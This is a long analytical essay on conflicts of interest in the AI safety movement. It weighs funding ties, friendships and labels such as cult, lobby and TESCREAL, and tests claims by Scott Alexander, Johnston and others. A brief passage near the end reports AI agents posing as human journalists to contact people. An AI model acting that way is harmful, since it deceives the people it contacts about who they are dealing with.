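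Anthropic's other arrangements could help separate the influence of money from that of friendship. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture therefore has a financial reason to please Anthropic. METR takes no fee, but some of its staff have friends at the labs. If both judged the same safeguard without seeing each other's drafts, and one was consistently harsher, that would hint at which tie has more influence, although METR's greater experience with frontier models might also explain the difference.

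### Who pays the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety organised the November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Two of the Center's early funders, Open Philanthropy and FTX, drew on fortunes partly invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave the Center more than $10 million in 2022 and 2023, and FTX gave it about $6.5 million before FTX collapsed.

So a group that Anthropic's investors helped build has led one of the harshest public attacks on the company. This is evidence against the idea that gratitude or the hope of another grant reliably keeps people quiet. But FTX no longer exists, and grants from 2023 are little evidence of whom the Center hoped to please in 2026. American charities can leave donors' names out of their public tax returns, but private foundations must list their grants, so Good Ventures' return for 2026 will show whether it was still giving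 directly to the Center that year.

In 2023 the Center's director, Hendrycks, also became a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic. He took a symbolic salary of one dollar and no shares, so he had little to gain financially. But the claim is that friendship and access influence public positions too, and a critic could argue that the statement served Anthropic's rival. An equally harsh statement about xAI would answer that suspicion.

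The list of signatories could provide a more general test. Someone could compare the share of signatories who work for organisations funded by Coefficient Giving with the share of such people in the whole field. If half of AI safety staff worked for these organisations but only a tenth of the signatories did, fear of the funder could explain the gap. The gap could also reflect selection, if Coefficient Giving prefers to fund people who think Anthropic is safer than its competitors.

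### When Good Ventures stopped paying

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, including rationalist projects such as Lightcone's. If its grants had been keeping Lightcone quiet, Lightcone should have become more outspoken afterwards.

Lightcone had already been outspoken while Open Philanthropy was still one of its main funders. In March 2023, it closed an office it ran in Berkeley for AI safety researchers. Oliver Habryka explained publicly that he was no longer confident that the community around the AI companies did more good than harm. He was especially critical of Anthropic's plan to build dangerous technology more carefully than its competitors, although Moskovitz had invested in the company.

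After the withdrawal, Habryka asked LessWrong's readers and other donors for $3 million and openly discussed Good Ventures' decision. Around the time of the cut, Lightcone also replied to critics of the Manifest conference by condemning the work of AI labs. The harsh opinions came before the funding was cut, so the cut cannot explain them. By 2026 Moskovitz was again helping to fund a Lightcone project, the grant programme Lightcone Commons, so years of public criticism had not made the break permanent.

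However, Habryka is unusually combative, and he could also get funding from Tallinn. A director with ten salaries to pay and only one funder might have kept quiet.

The withdrawal is also a flawed experiment, because Good Ventures did not choose its targets at random. Moskovitz said that supporting controversial groups hurt his reputation and took up his attention. A group that knew this might speak more cautiously to regain his funding, or more openly because it had already lost it. Criticism of AI companies was also becoming more common for other reasons.

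A comparison group would help with that last problem. Suppose that 10% of Lightcone's posts about AI companies were critical before the cut and 30% afterwards, while at a similar group that kept its grants the share rose from 10% to 25%. The estimated effect of losing the money would be

(30 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 5 percentage points,

instead of the 20 that Lightcone's figures suggest on their own. The estimate would be sound only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

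Grantmakers could use their own files to run a stronger test, comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Readers who did not know which applicants were funded could rate what each one said about the funder and the AI companies over the next few years. A difference that appeared only after the decision would be good evidence of funder influence, because funders' preference for people who already agreed with them could not easily explain it.

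Medical researchers have studied the effects of sponsorship statistically for decades. A Cochrane review of drug and device studies found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. That is a reason to take seriously the worry that funding shapes positions on AI, but the figure does not apply directly, because a drug maker usually pays for a study of its own product, whereas many AI safety grants come from donors who are afraid of AI.

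### Scott Alexander's defence

By October 2026, AI companies were warning about their own products in increasingly dire terms. Cynics suggested that the companies might be advertising how powerful their models were, or distracting people from plagiarism and water use. The most popular theory was regulatory capture, in which the companies hoped for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few large firms. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) called all of these explanations "clearly false" and gave three arguments.

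He first argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

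The survey is strong evidence that concern about extinction is not confined to people with shares in AI companies. But Alexander's argument depends on comparing academics with company staff, and the figures he quotes combine all respondents. The wording of the question also affected the results in the previous round, a year earlier, when the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%. Grace is also a member of the rationalist community, though most of her respondents are not.

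Alexander adds the examples of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander's own account of Hinton's resignation shows. But Hinton became more vocal after leaving, when he had less to gain from Google's success. LeCun runs an AI company and says he isn't worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if owning an AI company led people to give warnings.

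The second argument is that the companies' leaders held these opinions before they had companies. Alexander's best evidence is a 62-page record of a debate on October 27, 2013, in which Dario Amodei discussed strategy for preventing an AI catastrophe with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and Anthropic was founded more than seven years later. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate so that competition would not push safety aside.

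The record of the 2013 debate shows that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Anthropic's products. But it is also evidence for a different charge, that a few people in one social circle, who already agreed with each other, later directed much of the field's money and founded one of its companies. Karnofsky took part in the debate too, and he went on to run the field's largest funder, oversee its grant to OpenAI and marry Amodei's sister.

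Alexander's third argument is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells customers its product might kill them takes a strange risk, and one that asks for regulation may get rules it doesn't want. This argument works well against the charge of deliberate deception, but less well against the milder suspicion that executives sincerely believe the warnings and also notice which versions of them are good for business.

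None of the three arguments accounts for donor selection, which can happen without a plot or insincerity. Suppose 500 of 1,000 AI researchers worry about extinction, and a donor pays 100 of those 500 to write about it full time.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 500 | 500 |
| Paid to write about extinction | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 400 | 500 |

A survey of all 1,000 would correctly show that half were worried, and most of those would have taken no money from the donor. But as with Holt's charities, a journalist looking for someone who studies extinction for a living would find only worried people. Alexander's evidence is consistent with this scenario, and also with one in which there is no donor and the worried researchers have the same opinions but less time to express them.

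### Leaving before the shares vest

People who give up money to speak provide stronger evidence against the idea that AI safety warnings are a corporate plot than people who merely have no shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Employees had to stay for six months before they could keep any of their shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

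Coxon had some financial conflict of interest because he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and he would have left OpenAI out if he were trying to raise the value of his shares. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

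Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about self-censorship, because people who censor themselves at work would be expected to speak more freely as they leave. Colleagues who stayed provide better evidence on that point. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger still had a job to lose, but Anthropic's leaders talk about extinction themselves, so he broke no taboo by agreeing that AI is dangerous. Admitting that the company had no plan was riskier.

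When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander rightly cites him as proof that the fears are sincere. But the agreement was a direct attempt to buy silence, and it shows that OpenAI thought former employees might value their shares more than their freedom to criticise. Kokotajlo is famous because he refused, while anyone who signed would have had to keep quiet about the agreement.

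### Should friends leave the labs?

Two weeks after defending the companies' sincerity, Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* that worried employees should not feel obliged to quit. He opposes a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause, but if governments won't agree to one, he wants companies that take safety seriously to stay in the lead and, near the end of the race, use that lead to make the most advanced AI safe. He therefore wants some careful people to keep working at the leading companies.

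Vitalik Buterin, one of the field's donors, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says he has counted Alexander among his heroes since his teens, but thinks the backup plan amounts to the accelerationists' programme, in which the good people build the dangerous machine first. His explanation is that the Bay Area's AI intellectuals have shifted from "large-coalition" towards "small-coalition" thinking.

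Buterin describes something close to the fourth route, in which beliefs spread among friends and nobody hides anything. Alexander's backup plan requires people to trust particular companies, and people trust a company more easily when their friends work there. If friendship explains the plan's appeal, support for it should be stronger among people who know lab employees well, and should have grown after they got to know those employees.

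The history doesn't fully fit this explanation. Alexander writes that preparing for such a race was the conventional wisdom in the AI safety community from its beginning until about 2023, so the idea is older than Anthropic. Since then, he says, newer members have moved towards the position he opposes, even as more of the community's friends got rich at the labs. A donor is also attacking the plan while a blogger defends it, the reverse of what would be expected if the donors' money had created support for the companies.

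Two writers are too few to show how friendship affects thousands of people. Alexander already surveys nearly 6,000 of his readers, and he could ask them how many close friends they have at frontier labs, when they met, and whether they think those friends should resign.

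## What commentators call the overlap, and how well each description fits

Without waiting for surveys like that, commentators have called the overlap a cult, a lobby, an industrial complex and a social scene, often using several of these names in one essay. The names describe different things, since a cult can exist without a billionaire's backing and a lobby can employ people who dislike one another. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) told NPR's audience that the wider debate also has many factions, not two sides.

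### What members believe

The comparison with religion is well supported. Cade Metz likened Lighthaven's reading group to a Bible study, and Duncan (2026) describes a stronger example in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. In December 2025 nearly 500 people attended Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony at a Berkeley music hall with readings, a choir of 28 and chandeliers that dimmed one by one. At the darkest point its creator, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%, and has described his role as that of a "village priest". Some of the audience worked for organisations that build AI or try to contain it.

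The ceremony gives people company and a way to face death, as churches do, but that has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Icelanders held a funeral for a glacier in 2019, and it didn't make the measurements of the ice any less accurate. ZMD objects to Metz that rationalists have written hundreds of thousands of words of argument, but theologians write long arguments too, so the objection doesn't refute the comparison to religion.

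Comparing the community to a congregation does not imply any of the three claims about composition, structure and influence, since a congregation can be poor, open to everyone and indifferent to its donors. The comparison is relevant to influence only if singing together makes it harder for people to disagree afterwards.

"Cult" is a much more serious charge, because it implies that a leader controls members' lives and makes it hard for them to leave. In *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, Gyges (2026) applies the word to Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle and calls everyone else in AI safety "a smokescreen for this core group". Gyges shows that Yudkowsky's ideas reached the founders of the AI companies. Sam Altman has written that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky and Elon Musk also both attended conferences in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and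 Mountain View that August, and Musk co-founded OpenAI that December.

Altman's testimony, together with two shared conferences that would prove little alone, makes a strong case for intellectual influence. But this evidence counts against the cult charge. Altman and Musk took an interest in Yudkowsky's subject and then built the kind of machine he wanted nobody to build, so he evidently had no control over them. Gyges also quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who calls the circle a sex cult and, in the same exchange, calls Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century". Roon's remarks are the opinions of someone whose employer Yudkowsky would like to stop, not a former member's account.

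Former members would be better witnesses. Duncan mentions people who describe the psychological workshops they attended as coercive, and a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. "Cult" may be the right word for some small groups, but it fits the wider community badly. Most respondents to the LessWrong census had never been to a meetup, and it's hard to control the daily life of someone who only reads a website. The smokescreen claim can't be tested, because even a researcher with no connection to Berkeley would count as part of the smokescreen.

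Eva Roytburg's Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) quotes a lighter reply to the cult label from Matthew Adelstein, a student with a prominent EA blog. He said he would like to see the cult that saves 50,000 lives a year. His reply doesn't rule out the label, because a group can save lives and still mistreat its members.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, and Émile P. Torres prefer to explain the movement by its intellectual ancestry. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies:

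- transhumanism
- extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the belief that superintelligent machines will soon transform the world
- cosmism, which looks forward to merging with machines and spreading through space
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism

In a 2024 paper in First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' attitudes remain widespread in the AGI movement, and that it builds systems that harm marginalised groups while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build testable tools for defined tasks instead of machines meant to do everything.

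The strongest part of their case is historical, because these movements did share people from early on. Nick Bostrom was on the first list of writers for Overcoming Bias and worked with the founders of effective altruism, and the Singularity Summit brought Yudkowsky together with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. The theory also offers an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal when so many narrower goals were available. That is a good question, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, poses on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

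The link to eugenics is harder to assess. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the pair coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics in the twenty-first century. Someone who starts from eugenics and looks for movements that grew out of it will find some, but may miss other influences on them, such as science fiction and Cold War research on computers. The 2024 dispute over Manifest's guests shows that some people at these events are still interested in race science, but it doesn't show that this interest motivates anyone who builds AI.

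In a 2023 reply for a transhumanist think tank, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They have a stake in the matter, but they are right that the philosophies conflict. TESCREAL includes both cosmism and effective altruism. Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, has spent decades trying to build AGI, and in September 2026 he attacked Jacob Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" with an effective altruist network behind him. Because the theory covers both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to ban it, we can't use it to predict what a believer will do about AI.

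Globaia, which has turned the paper into a data set, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. This caveat is fair to individuals, but it also means that TESCREAL works better as a history of founders and patrons than as a description of the people at a conference. The theory requires that influence come from the ideas themselves, with money determining only which ideas get institutional support.

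### What the money buys

Politico published the best-known version of the lobbying accusation in October 2023. According to Fortune's (2023) summary, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would bind the companies sooner.

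Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded $2,869,940 for that year's class of technology policy fellows, who worked on AI and biosecurity. Fortune wrote that the funder was "covertly" wielding influence, which is too strong for a grant that anyone can find on the donor's website, though few people who met a fellow in a Senate office would have thought to look. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million in seed funding to the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows. The two sums are so close that they may be the same money, so adding them could count it twice.

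Outside groups often pay for staff in Congress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, has placed scientists there since 1973. The charge therefore needs evidence of what these fellows did. A researcher could compare the bills and hearing questions of offices that took a fellow with those of offices that asked for one and didn't get one.

Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, has described a subtler way for a lobby to help the companies. She writes that many EA institutions don't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so could lose them influence with the labs. If she is right, donors can affect the debate without telling any fellow what to say, because some campaigns never start without their funding.

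David Sacks makes almost the opposite charge. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of EA billionaires whose "propaganda money" had paid for a worldwide campaign of alarm. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose tally of the donations he relied on, has also mapped hundreds of organisations and concluded that they are "not a grassroots movement". Sacks's main evidence that the campaign worked, which Roytburg reports, is a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

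China and the United States differ in many ways besides their exposure to effective altruists. China's government controls the press, for example, and most Chinese adults have seen technology and incomes improve together. The poll would be better evidence if it showed opinion worsening in the United States as the donations grew, and worsening less in other rich countries where the donors spent little.

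If the donors' money had created the distrust, as Sacks argues, the public's worries should resemble the donors'. Adelstein told Fortune that most people worry instead about cheating, bias and jobs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. That is strong evidence against Sacks for the period he was writing about, but it is weaker for late 2026, because Coxon's resignation put extinction in the news for weeks.

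Sacks is right that people pay to spread the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering at a Bay Area venue where a panel that included Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, taught safety advocates how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, trains people to make videos on the subject for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Open Philanthropy's reply to Fortune, that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and also values AI's benefits, doesn't contradict any of this. But the existence of an organised campaign doesn't show that it has had much effect on public opinion.

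Critics also accuse the companies of using their own warnings to pursue regulatory capture. As Ough (2026) describes the argument in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, frightening statements excite investors and worry the public, the public demands regulation, and the big labs shape the rules so that newcomers can't afford to experiment.

The invented ferry owner Mara Holt could do the same. Suppose her company earns $50 million a year and her only rival earns $1 million. If a new law makes every ferry company spend $500,000 a year on inspections, they take 1% of her company's income and half of her rival's. She might welcome the law even if she thought her boats were already safe. But if the law exempts companies that earn less than $5 million, the rival pays nothing and Holt's advantage disappears.

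The text of a bill is therefore better evidence of capture than its supporters' motives. Rules that apply only to the largest companies are unlikely to crush start-ups, and a ban on superintelligence, which Ough reports Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that September, would be unlikely to help Anthropic. It is still reasonable to suspect capture when a bill would require costly licences and paperwork from every developer.

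### Who knows whom

Duncan's description is more modest than the list of scandals in his essay. He calls the people in it a social scene, "not a secret society coordinating over dinner," whose overlapping friendships, funding and romances run through the institutions now asking for the public's trust on AI. This description fits the facts better than any other. It needs only the composition and structure claims, and the marriages, shared houses and job histories around METR and Coefficient Giving are enough to support it.

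The description of the overlap as a social scene with overlapping friendships and money fits so well partly because it is so broad. It also fits country music in Nashville and the foreign policy establishment in Washington. The interesting question is whether the friendships interfere with work that requires distance, such as evaluating a company's models.

Greenwood (2026) raises that question through satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. The piece describes fictional "Drone Safety Researchers" who share group houses and parties with the better-paid employees of the drone companies they are supposed to check. The researchers ignore drones that fall on people's heads because they are busy preparing for superintelligent dogs with thumbs. The companies propose something like a "regulatory cartel", with the same researchers as overseers.

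The description makes a good point about overseers who go to parties with the people they oversee, and that point would still hold if the danger were real. The mention of dogs is meant to make the danger sound absurd.

Greenwood's essay links to Gyges's newsletter as its source for the claim that some of these people attend the same orgies, so the two pieces are not independent evidence for it.

Venkatesh Rao is less critical of the people but more worried about their power. He thinks the goals of what he calls the "EA formation" are mostly good and describes his friends in it as at least as honest as he is. He objects to how they reason, saying they are good at putting numbers on uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. For instance, a grantmaker might lower their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from 80% to 60% after a long argument and feel humble, without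 asking whether other people would value the same things or why grantmakers should set the priorities. Rao thinks this style of reasoning is dangerous when combined with a strong urge to act, and that the formation's growing power needs checks and balances.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar criticism of existential risk research in 2021, and the reaction they described partly supports Rao. But he infers a habit of mind from the outside, and the group's members disagree about fundamental questions. Vitalik Buterin and Scott Alexander, for example, disagreed over whether to trust the labs. Rao's claim could be tested by asking grantmakers for examples of times they abandoned a method of comparing causes instead of adjusting a number in it.

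Rao's call for checks doesn't depend on the psychology. One funder supplies around 70% of the AI safety money that Weiss-Blatt counted, and seven founders from the same circles control one of the leading labs. Power that concentrated would need outside scrutiny even if everyone who held it reasoned well. The scrutiny would have to come from people whose jobs don't depend on the same donors, such as government evaluators or university researchers with public grants.

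Sympathetic critics think the circle's narrowness harms its cause. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the movement's mistakes, "being too insular" was among the most common complaints, according to Transformer. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, answered that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

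Transformer argues that the AI safety movement is too small to win. A march in San Francisco in March 2026 to stop the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Far more Americans are angry about lost jobs, surveillance and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that these problems have the same cause, a few unaccountable billionaires with enormous power, and that safety advocates should join the people already affected.

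Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, disagrees. According to Transformer, he values the movement's expert credibility and the public's mild support for regulation, and fears that a badly run popular campaign would ruin both. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he warned that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem on a small scale the same year. It hired John Sherman, a television producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted with him about two weeks later over a podcast clip in which he talked about burning down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

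Coxon's resignation partly supports both views. A single insider with technical credentials drew more attention to extinction risk than any march had, which supports Leicht's view of where the movement's strength lies. But that attention came from the general public, and the politicians who responded acted because voters were suddenly worried, which supports the other view.

Transformer has financial ties to this circle. It receives funding from Coefficient Giving and belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, for which Jaan Tallinn's grant round recommended $783,000 in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). An article urging the donors' friends to look beyond their own circle is not an obvious way to please the donors, though it does assume that the cause deserves to win.

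### A tool of the companies or a threat to them

A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil". The two camps mostly agree about the facts but disagree about who benefits from them.

| Fact | Evidence of a tool of the AI companies | Evidence of a threat to them |
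|---|---|---|
| Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | The movement's donors profit when the company does | Donors and insiders can run one campaign for regulation |
| Open Philanthropy paid for policy fellows | The fellows distract Congress from present harms | The fellows bring activists' ideas into government |
| The labs' leaders warn of extinction | The warnings advertise the product | The warnings frighten voters into demanding strict laws |
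| METR reviews Anthropic's safety claims | Friends of the staff are poor inspectors | Ideological outsiders get inside a private company |

The last row has the clearest contrast. Gyges objected in an earlier essay that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it, while Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that METR would restrain the companies too much. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, compares safety evaluators to a "censorship industry" that it says grew up around social media and in which partisan experts posed as neutral. Its evidence includes the METR chief executive's opinions on open borders and METR's collaboration with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government.

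Neither fact is evidence about whether METR's reports are accurate. Someone who favours open borders can measure how fast a model writes code, and working with RAND doesn't make a group a party to RAND's government contracts. Gyges's objection is better, because a friendship with someone at Anthropic is at least a reason to judge Anthropic leniently.

Some critics combine the two readings, and the result can contradict itself. The researcher Parker Thayer saw Coxon's thread as the start of a well-funded operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". He also pointed out that Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose money supports the safety groups, had invested in Anthropic. But such regulation would cost them a fortune. Thayer's facts fit a plan for mild rules that protect Anthropic, or a sincere campaign by people willing to lose money, but not the plot he described.

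The contradiction shrinks if critics stop treating the AI industry as one interest. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, a second fund, Innovation Council Action, which has Sacks's blessing, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 elections. On the other side, Gizmodo reported that a new pro-safety group expected money from Anthropic's executives and employees. By October 2026 the safety groups had become a major source of campaign money, while Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter.

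So someone could consistently believe that the safety movement helps Anthropic and threatens the start-ups in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio. One test of the first belief is whether people with a stake in Anthropic fund groups that want to stop it. Tallinn's 2025 round recommended about $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, though all but $215,000 depended on MIRI raising matching gifts from other donors. Even with that condition, the offer would be odd if Tallinn's aim were to protect his Anthropic shares.

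Views also divide less neatly along party lines than the politicians' speeches suggest. The same round included a recommendation of $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes Trump supporters who side with the safety campaigners, partly because of what chatbots have done to children. On the left, Sanders visited Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. Torres, who thinks their worldview descends from eugenics, later signed a statement against Anthropic that Soares also signed.

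In October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, cited suspected coordination to explain why the company was sending subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to AI safety nonprofits. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that after Musk sued OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit, the company found it suspicious that several organisations also opposed its restructuring. One of them, Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's case.

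Groups that share a mission often object to the same thing without coordinating, as several environmental charities would to one oil pipeline. A court can settle from the documents whether Musk was behind the critics. But a small charity has to spend time and pay legal fees to answer a subpoena even if it has nothing to hide, so the accusation can weaken a critic without being proved.

### Ten thousand tweets

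The descriptions spread fastest in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Johnston (2026), a journalist, tried to find out who was spreading them and published his results on September 25 as *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* in Model Republic, an online publication about the AI industry. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability laws make regulation unnecessary.

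All nine had existed for a long time and rose sharply after the resignation. Johnston concluded that a network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had largely produced and amplified them. He named Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors. The White House itself shared a Pentagon account's post saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

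Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI, and he thinks they deserve scepticism too. He also concedes that some of the busiest critics have no known ties to the industry. They include Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", as well as Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left who dismisses the fears as industry hype.

His method can show that people with industry ties posted a lot. It can't show what share of the critics they are, because he went looking for accounts that pushed the narrative. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

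| | Critics | Tweets each | Total tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Without industry ties | 950 | 2 | 1,900 |

People with industry ties wrote 51% of these tweets but make up only 5% of the critics. They run all 50 of the busiest accounts. Johnston could be right about who generated the discussion even if most people who dislike the safety movement have had no contact with lobbyists.

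The sudden rise is weak evidence of coordination. A resignation thread with 173 million views would prompt a burst of posts from people with opinions about AI, and Johnston suggests that an essay by Dario Amodei prompted the attention to METR. Counting the safety side's tweets the same way would have helped, because they must have risen too. Payments to the people posting, or dated instructions shared among them, would be evidence of a campaign.

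Thayer had used much the same method two weeks earlier to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Ough, Thayer looked at who had shared Coxon's thread in its first minutes, found accounts of people who warn about AI extinction, and traced the groups around them to Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Coxon's friends and followers would be the first to see his post whether or not anyone had coordinated the sharing. Musk replied to Thayer that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been laid long before. Later that month, Musk and other lab leaders endorsed finding ways to pace AI development.

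Both men showed that allies share one another's posts. Johnston had the larger sample and was more careful about exceptions, but he has ties of his own. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a charity Johnston founded and runs that investigates AI companies. In late 2024 he wrote on Manifund's grantmaking site that most of the group's money came from individual donors. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's only round in the second half of that year distributed Tallinn's money, and Scott Alexander was one of the 12 people who recommended grants, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

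So the writer who traced the critics' money had accepted some from an Anthropic investor. The sum is tiny compared with Leading the Future's $100 million, and Midas does not appear among the grants the fund published for 2025. But the figures for Midas are almost two years older than the analysis, and its budget may have changed a lot. According to the fundraising page *Make Sure AI Benefits Everyone*, the group's policy is to take no money from the companies it monitors or their leaders, which still allows donations from shareholders like Tallinn.

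Johnston's earlier work suggests that he is good at finding out what an account is doing but less reliable at identifying who is behind it. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode forwarded him a strange email from a supposed reporter in April 2026. Johnston found that AI had probably written the email, and that the news site behind it used AI agents posing as journalists. He also suggested a link to OpenAI. Landymore called that link "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising" in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

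His remarks about fundraising are also evidence about donors. He said Midas had heard that some institutions found the group hard to support because its work was so adversarial and carried legal and reputational risk. He was asking for money at the time, and "too adversarial" is a flattering reason for a rejection. If it was the true reason, charities that confront AI companies by name will tend to stay small, whatever their donors privately think of the companies.
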